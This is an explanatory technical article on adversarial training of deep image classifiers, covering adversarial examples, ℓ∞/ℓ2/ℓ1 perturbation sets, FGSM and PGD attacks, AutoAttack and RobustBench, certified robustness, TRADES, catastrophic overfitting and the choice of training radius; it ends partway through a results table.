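# Adversarial training of deep classifiers and how its robustness depends on the training perturbations

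## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to withstand inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it err. During training, the developer generates such inputs and trains the classifier on them with their correct labels. The developer must first choose which kinds of alteration to generate. Training on tiny changes to every pixel of an image may also protect the classifier against a large change to a few pixels, but how much it does so varies a good deal from case to case. Most of the research, and therefore most of the vocabulary, concerns images.

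### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an input x and picks one of K classes. For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, x is a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A deep classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute one score per class. The scores are called logits, written z₁ to z_K, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

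Training needs a measure of how wrong the logits are. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class and pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is the probability of class i, computed from the logits z. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 3, 1 and 0, and the image shows a cat, the probability of "cat" is about 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Swapping the first two logits lowers the probability to 0.11 and raises the loss to 2.17.

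Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's weights (the numbers inside its layers) and adjusts them to bring the loss down. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input: 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one value in the image increases. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

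∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

The first coefficient is negative, so a small step along this gradient tends to lower the correct class's score and raise the others, with the most weight on the most likely wrong classes. An attacker can take this step without changing the classifier.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r to an image x, in Euclidean length, that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They solved this problem approximately with a general-purpose optimiser. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a varied set of photographs correctly, but labelled them "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples.

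Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, the digits became barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks also misclassified some of the images altered to mislead the first, but the rate depended heavily on the pair of networks. Among six digit classifiers, it ranged from 2% to 87%.

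A year later a much cheaper recipe appeared. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the input gradient once, kept only its signs, and moved every value in the image by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Their best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon after a perturbation with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The original and perturbed pictures look identical to a person.

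Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the combined effect of many small changes. If a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε, with the sign chosen to match its weight, changes the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands, even though no input changes by more than ε. The argument is exact for a linear model but only suggestive for a deep one. Still, the one-step attack it inspired produced a 99.9% error rate on a simple digit classifier with a step size of 0.25, and 87% on a deeper network for small colour photographs with a step size of 0.1.

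### Perturbation sets and distances

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a classifier gets it wrong. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ that the attacker may make. Researchers often call it the threat model, although that term can also cover what the attacker knows. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker who knows the classifier completely, and note that researchers normally choose Δ so that no allowed change alters the true label.

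Most perturbation sets limit the size of the change, and there are several ways to measure size. Three recur throughout the literature:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

The perturbation set then contains every change that moves the image by a distance of at most some radius ε and keeps its pixel values between 0 and 1.

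Two changes to a 32×32 colour image show how the distances differ. The first changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The second changes a single value by 1, for instance by switching one pixel's red from fully off to fully on.

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value moved by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
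| Usual radius for images of this size | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.5 | 12 |

The first change just fits within the usual ℓ∞ limit, but it is three and a half times the ℓ2 limit and eight times the ℓ1 limit. The second is twice the ℓ2 limit and about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, but the ℓ1 limit allows twelve such changes at once. Within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change one value by 0.5, or all of them by a little over two brightness steps. None of the three sets contains another, so a classifier that withstands every change in one set may still fail on changes from another.

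The radii in the table are the customary ones for CIFAR-10, the field's main test dataset. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs, with 10,000 of the photographs reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. An ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each value regardless of resolution, but the same change per value produces a larger ℓ2 distance in a larger image. At 224×224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6. The ℓ2 radius for ImageNet is less settled, and researchers use values between 0.5 and 3. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits used in early experiments, is easy enough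 that its customary ℓ∞ radius is 0.3.

These sets are chosen for convenience. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a slight rotation or colour shift can exceed all these limits and still leave the picture easily recognisable.

### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated perturbation set, and it depends on both the attack and the set. The best CIFAR-10 model in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 95.13%. Its robust accuracy is 91.74% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255. A network with ordinary training usually has a robust accuracy at or near zero at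 the larger radius.

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a list. Suppose that, out of ten images, an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 and an ℓ2 attack succeeds on images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% against each attack, but union accuracy is 40%, because only four images survive both. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, and it falls well below them when the attacks succeed on different images. Papers mostly use the term for attacks whose perturbations are measured with different distances.

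Measured robust accuracy depends on how good the attack is. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change in the perturbation set, and computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. An attack instead searches the set for a change that causes an error. If it finds one, the input is vulnerable, but it can miss one that a better search would find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

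The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein tested one published CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0.00% under another, both at 8/255. Its developers had reported 31.4%. The gradient formula above partly explains such gaps. When p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every term becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow, which is a form of gradient masking. For another model, Croce and Hein found that almost all the gradient's entries were zero for this reason. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

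### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed group of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the perturbation set. Both shorten their steps automatically when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and checks their effect on the model's scores. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so AutoAttack's result is a union accuracy within one perturbation set. On one CIFAR-10 model, 31.19% of images were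 still classified correctly after the best single attack, and 29.35% after all four. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same output each time and run no optimisation while classifying, because defences without these properties often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one model whose paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack found 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.40%. The leaderboard now flags entries where Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by a clear margin, and it lists both AutoAttack's figure and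 the lowest that anyone has obtained.

That second figure can change the ranking. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) added an operation to the leading CIFAR-10 model that damps small variations in its internal signals, and reported that AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the new operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench lists the unmodified model first.

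Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, which date from 2018 to 2024:

| Dataset and perturbation set | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

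Each row evaluates models under the same distance used to train them, so the averages do not show how an ℓ∞ model would perform under an ℓ2 attack.

### Certified and measured robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the classifier's answer on a particular input, so it holds even against attacks within that set that nobody has invented yet. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

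Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain certificates for large networks. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network picks most often. If the top class has probability p_A under noise of standard deviation σ and the runner-up has p_B, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

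R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, a top class at 97.7% and a runner-up at 2.3%, R comes to 0.5. The two probabilities are estimates from sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than absolute certainty. It also covers only the ℓ2 ball for which it was derived.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified at most 12%. Later methods have improved on these results, but Huang and colleagues still describe certified defences as often slow to run or weaker than adversarial training under actual attack. A low certified figure may mean that the classifier is fragile, or that the proof technique is too weak to verify the robustness it has.

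Verified accuracy and accuracy under attack are occasionally close. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The difference is only 64 of the 10,000 test images, which were neither verified as robust nor successfully attacked.

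## How adversarial training generates examples and learns from them

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack in 2014. Most later work follows the more general formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a single optimisation problem:

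min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

- θ stands for all the classifier's weights.
- (x, y) is an image with its correct label, and D is the distribution that such pairs come from. E is the average over D, which in practice means an average over the training images.
- Δ is the perturbation set, and δ is one change from it.
- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss, usually cross-entropy, on the altered image with the original label.

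The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause. The outer minimum is reached at the weights that make this worst-case loss lowest on average. If that average is close to zero, hardly any allowed change can cause an error, whichever attack is used to search for one.

Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, and each image needs its own search, repeated whenever the weights change. Training therefore replaces the maximum with the best change a short attack can find. As a result, the weight updates depend only on the changes this attack produces, even though the objective is defined over all of Δ.

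### One training step

Training proceeds in batches of, say, 128 images. For each batch, the program does the following:

```
take a batch of images x with labels y
δ ← a random point in Δ
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · (steepest step for g)
    δ ← closest allowed change to δ        # projection
θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
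```

The repeated part is PGD, which keeps the weights fixed and finds a separate δ for each image in the batch. The last line is an ordinary training update on the altered images, with learning rate η. The program then discards δ. By the time the same image is used again, the weights have changed and the old δ may no longer be harmful.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and K = 7 steps of α = 2/255. These steps can move a value by up to 14 brightness levels, nearly the full width of the interval from −8 to +8. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used the same radius and step size, but with ten steps.

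Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out an isolated, higher maximum that gradient-based attacks would miss.

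### The steepest step for each distance

A PGD step should raise the loss as much as possible for its size. For a small step v, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢvᵢ, where g is the gradient. The best v of size 1 depends on how size is measured, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

Under the ℓ∞ distance, each vᵢ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others. Each term gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ is 1 if gᵢ is positive and −1 if gᵢ is negative, so the best step is sign(g).

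Under the ℓ2 distance, v has Euclidean length 1, so the sum equals the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and v. It is largest when g and v point in the same direction, so v = g/‖g‖₂.

Under the ℓ1 distance, the absolute values of v's coordinates add up to 1. Each unit of change to coordinate i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the loss rises most when all of the change goes to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|.

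For a gradient of (6, −3, 2), the steps are:

| Distance | Steepest step of size 1 | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 11 |
| ℓ2 | (0.86, −0.43, 0.29) | 7 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0) | 6 |

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the ℓ∞ step once, at full size ε, from the unaltered image.

Projection also depends on the distance. For ℓ∞, the program clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it scales δ down to length ε if δ is longer than that. For ℓ1, it subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every entry, stopping at zero, until the magnitudes add up to ε. In all three cases, the altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

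### Two steps by hand

Take an image with just two values, (0.40, 0.60), an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.06. Suppose that near this image the loss is

L = 1 + 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 50δ₁δ₂,

so that its gradient is (4 + 50δ₂, −2 + 50δ₁). The last term bends the loss surface, as the layers of a deep network do.

Let the random start be δ = (0.02, −0.01), where the loss is 1.09. The gradient there is (3.5, −1), with signs (+, −). The first step moves δ to (0.08, −0.07) and raises the loss to 1.18. This point is inside the allowed set, so projection doesn't change it.

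At the new point, the gradient is (0.5, 2). Its second entry has changed sign, so the second step raises both values, to (0.14, −0.01). The first entry exceeds 0.10, so projection clips it, giving (0.10, −0.01), where the loss is 1.37. The altered image is (0.50, 0.59). Two more steps would reach (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is 1.70, the highest in the set.

FGSM does much worse here. At δ = (0, 0) the gradient is (4, −2), so FGSM moves in one step to (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 1.10, barely above the 1.00 of the unaltered image. The gradient is correct at the starting point, but long before the edge of the set it is no longer a reliable estimate of how the loss changes.

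With an ℓ2 limit of 0.10, projection would instead shrink the point before the last projection, (0.14, −0.01), to about (0.0997, −0.0071). With an ℓ1 limit of 0.10, projection would move it to (0.10, 0), removing the smaller change.

### Sparse steps for ℓ1 attacks

The ℓ1 step is the best one to first order, but it makes the attack slow. At each step, the attack computes the gradient for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and then changes only one of them. A value in the middle of its range can move by only 0.5, so using up the usual radius of 12 takes at least 24 such values and therefore at least 24 steps. That is usually too much computation for training. The attack may also keep selecting a value that has already reached 0 or 1 and cannot move further.

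Tramèr and Boneh's sparse ℓ1 descent attack, SLIDE, changes a group of values at each step. It replaces the gradient entries whose magnitude is above a chosen percentile with their signs, sets the rest to zero and scales the result to the desired ℓ1 size. At the 99th percentile, a step on a CIFAR-10 image changes about 31 values. SLIDE also ignores entries that would push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. For the gradient (6, −3, 2), keeping the two largest entries gives a step of (0.5, −0.5, 0) at ℓ1 size 1. The predicted rise in loss is 4.5, less than the 6 from changing only the first value, but the attack spreads the perturbation across values much faster.

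In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on undefended models, SLIDE reached far higher losses than ℓ1 PGD with the single-coordinate step. It also matched EAD, a slower optimisation attack. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 changes, SLIDE and EAD each left 66.6% of the test images correctly classified.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The last line of the training step treats δ as a constant. That needs a justification, because the worst δ depends on the weights and shifts when they change. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss on one image, and δ* for the change that causes it at the current weights. Under Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, if the loss is smooth in θ and δ* is the only worst change, then

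∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Since φ is the maximum loss over all changes, at any weights it is at least as high as the loss for the fixed change δ*. At the current weights the two are equal. If one smooth curve lies on or above another and touches it at a point, the two have the same slope there. The program can therefore compute the gradient of φ by finding δ*, holding it fixed and taking the ordinary gradient of the loss.

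Deep networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land on a kink. PGD also finds local maxima, whereas the theorem requires the global one. They argued that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst loss for that region, though not necessarily over all of Δ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which using the wrong point gives a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

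A different problem arises when several changes are tied for worst. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. A small case shows what can go wrong. Suppose two changes are equally bad, and their loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of −η(1, 2) lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η, so the worst loss goes up, however small η is. A step of −η(1, 0), against the average of the two gradients, lowers both.

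Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this observation. It combines the gradients from several adversarial examples into one direction that should lower the worst loss. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than plain PGD training in the early stages for networks with smooth activations and without batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales signals. Plain PGD training did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. The main support for the usual update is therefore empirical and comes from Mądry and colleagues' runs, in which the loss on newly generated adversarial examples fell steadily.

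### The TRADES objective

The min-max objective gives no separate weight to unaltered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an objective called TRADES that does. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model has a natural error of 4.87% and, at a perturbation size of 8/255, a boundary error of at least 23.10%.

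TRADES has one term for each part. With more than two classes, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) presents it, the loss for one image is essentially

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{δ∈Δ} KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are the same and grows as they become more different. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term penalises the largest shift in the probabilities that an allowed change can cause, and it does not use the correct label. PGD still generates the examples, but its steps now increase the divergence.

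The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and stability under perturbation. At β = 0, the objective is that of ordinary training. As β grows, the classifier gives up accuracy to keep its answers stable. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct label flips every ε. A very small β leads to a classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly, but an attacker who can move inputs by ε can make it fail on all of them. A very large β leads to a classifier that always gives the same answer, so it is wrong half the time whether or not it is attacked.

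Real images are not arranged in stripes as narrow as ε, so the example proves only that such a conflict can exist. Still, it explains why TRADES makes the balance adjustable. Huang and colleagues use the TRADES loss and note that much recent work does too.

### The cost of training

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Adversarial training with K attack steps computes K + 1, so Mądry and colleagues' seven-step recipe computes eight. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the original CIFAR-10 code on a single consumer graphics card, which took 83 hours.

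Much of that time was avoidable. Wong and colleagues switched to a smaller network, used lower-precision arithmetic and let the learning rate rise and fall once over the run. They measured how long three methods took to reach 45% robust accuracy at 8/255. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training attack | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
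| "Free" training, 8 repeats | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

"Free" adversarial training, an earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues, uses one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats this several times on each batch. An epoch takes about as much computation as in standard training, but the method needs many more epochs. FGSM training computes two gradients per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, so an epoch takes about a quarter as long as with seven-step PGD. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used FGSM to train a model in 12 hours, and it kept 43% accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Free training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy.

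### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training has a serious weakness, which was already visible in Mądry and colleagues' results. They trained the same large network in three ways and tested each version on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
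| Altered with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-altered images more accurately than unaltered ones, which suggests that the alterations themselves revealed the correct label. It misclassified every image when PGD made the alterations within the same radius.

Wong and colleagues found that this failure happens suddenly, and named it catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

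Wong and colleagues addressed the collapse by starting FGSM from a random point in the set. With a step of 10/255, this gave 46.06% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 0.00% for FGSM from the unaltered image and 50.69% for seven-step PGD training. With a step of 16/255, the collapse returned. When training succeeds, the robustness seems to be real. On MNIST, with networks small enough for exact verification, verified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

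One explanation for the random start's success came from Wong and colleagues. FGSM from the unaltered image either moves each value up or down by exactly ε or leaves it unchanged, so a network could learn to withstand only those changes. A random start also produces changes of intermediate sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner of the allowed set, so that each value again changed by exactly ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. Training on corner examples is evidently enough, provided that the attack picks harmful corners.

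They attribute the collapse to the shape of the loss. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere in the set. To check this, they measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point in the set. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradient at the image barely predicted the gradient elsewhere in the set. The hand-worked example above is a mild version of this. Once the gradient varies this much, FGSM produces harmless examples, so the training loss stays low and training no longer corrects the problem. This is a form of gradient masking that training itself creates.

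On this account, a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got nearly the same robust accuracy without randomness by cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 (45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start). A random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was back to zero. Two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger radii than FGSM. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at the usual radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

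FGSM training and PGD training at 8/255 have the same objective and perturbation set, but FGSM training can end with no robustness and PGD training with about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar effect with the ℓ1 distance. When SLIDE changed the same fraction of values at every training step, the model overfitted to that pattern and was not robust to ℓ1 changes in general. They solved this by drawing the percentile that sets the fraction at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack. Predicting what a classifier will withstand requires knowing which examples its training attack produced, because the stated radius and distance only limit which examples are possible.

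### Remedies and recent findings

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and ended training when accuracy on the attacked images suddenly dropped. For FGSM without a random start, this preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended so soon.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows as the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point diverge. GradAlign prevented collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, and at radii up to 32/255 in shorter runs. It makes FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of its speed advantage.

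Other remedies change how the one-step attack starts or how far it goes. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise and skips the projection, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) explains. Some methods reuse perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced one such method and reports that an ordinary random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Another approach lets the network collapse and then repairs it. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a few batches of PGD training after each collapse restored robustness, even though the FGSM attack had no random start.

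*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a planted trigger pattern. Here the trigger is the perturbation from the training attack, which would fit the strangely high accuracy on FGSM-altered images.

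Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches to track the collapse in robustness. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights, with recent values counting for more, stayed at 44–46% under the same attack throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss did little to favor the robust weights.

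Weak attacks can fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing under ten-step PGD. The clearest early sign was a growing difference between the directions of the training attack and of PGD. It began 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so checks made once per epoch would miss it.

To prevent collapse, Pan tests the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits for the clean and altered images. Half of this method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none did with them, and the models trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.15%, slightly above that of a multi-step method that needed about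 twice as much computation. The resets did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

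## Robustness within one distance: radius, data and model size

When the training attack and the test attack use the same distance, their perturbation sets differ only in radius, and the smaller set lies inside the larger. A classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 on an image therefore also withstands every change up to 4/255. However, training with a large radius lowers accuracy on images that an attacker has altered only slightly or not at all.

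### The choice of radius

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, at ℓ∞ radii of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and tested each model at all five radii with 20-step PGD. A radius of 0 means ordinary training for the models and unaltered images for the tests. The best result in each column is in bold.

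| Training radius | Test: 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09%** | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | **86.80%** | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | **79.28%** | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | **65.71%** | **43.10%** |

Training at a radius of 8/255 instead of 0 raises accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 43.10% and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Training at too small a radius reduces accuracy more than training at too large a radius. The model trained at 2/255 is 14.4 points less accurate than the model trained at 8/255 when both are tested at 8/255, but only 3.5 points more accurate when both are tested at 2/255.

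The model trained at the test radius wins every column except 4/255, where the 8/255 model is slightly ahead. AutoAttack also puts the 8/255 model ahead there, 56.97% to 56.07%. Hou and Liu repeated the experiment with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and on two more datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (64×64 photographs in 200 classes). Across all six grids, the matched model has the best PGD result in 24 of 30 columns. In the other six, the model trained at the next larger radius wins by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Margins that small may be partly noise, but all six suggest that training slightly above the expected attack size loses little robustness at that size.

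### A network that takes the radius as an input

A developer who wants the best figure in every column would need five models. Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network tries to replace them with one. It takes the radius ε as a second input, alongside the image. A set of sine and cosine functions turns ε into a list of numbers, from which a small extra network computes a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the classifier's internal signals. A signal h then becomes

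(1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε).

All other weights are the same for every radius, so the additions enlarge ResNet-18 by only 4.6%. During training, the program draws a radius ε at random, attacks the image within that radius and gives the network the same ε. For the CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18, it drew 0 with probability 3/7 and each of the other four radii with probability 1/7. In the trained network, the scale falls as ε grows in all 16 layers that Hou and Liu list, by at most four percentage points, so a larger radius slightly damps the network's internal signals.

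Under PGD, the single network beats the matched ResNet-18 at every radius except 0. Under AutoAttack, it does so only at 1/255:

| Test radius | Matched model, PGD | Conditional network, PGD | Matched model, AutoAttack | Conditional network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
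| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

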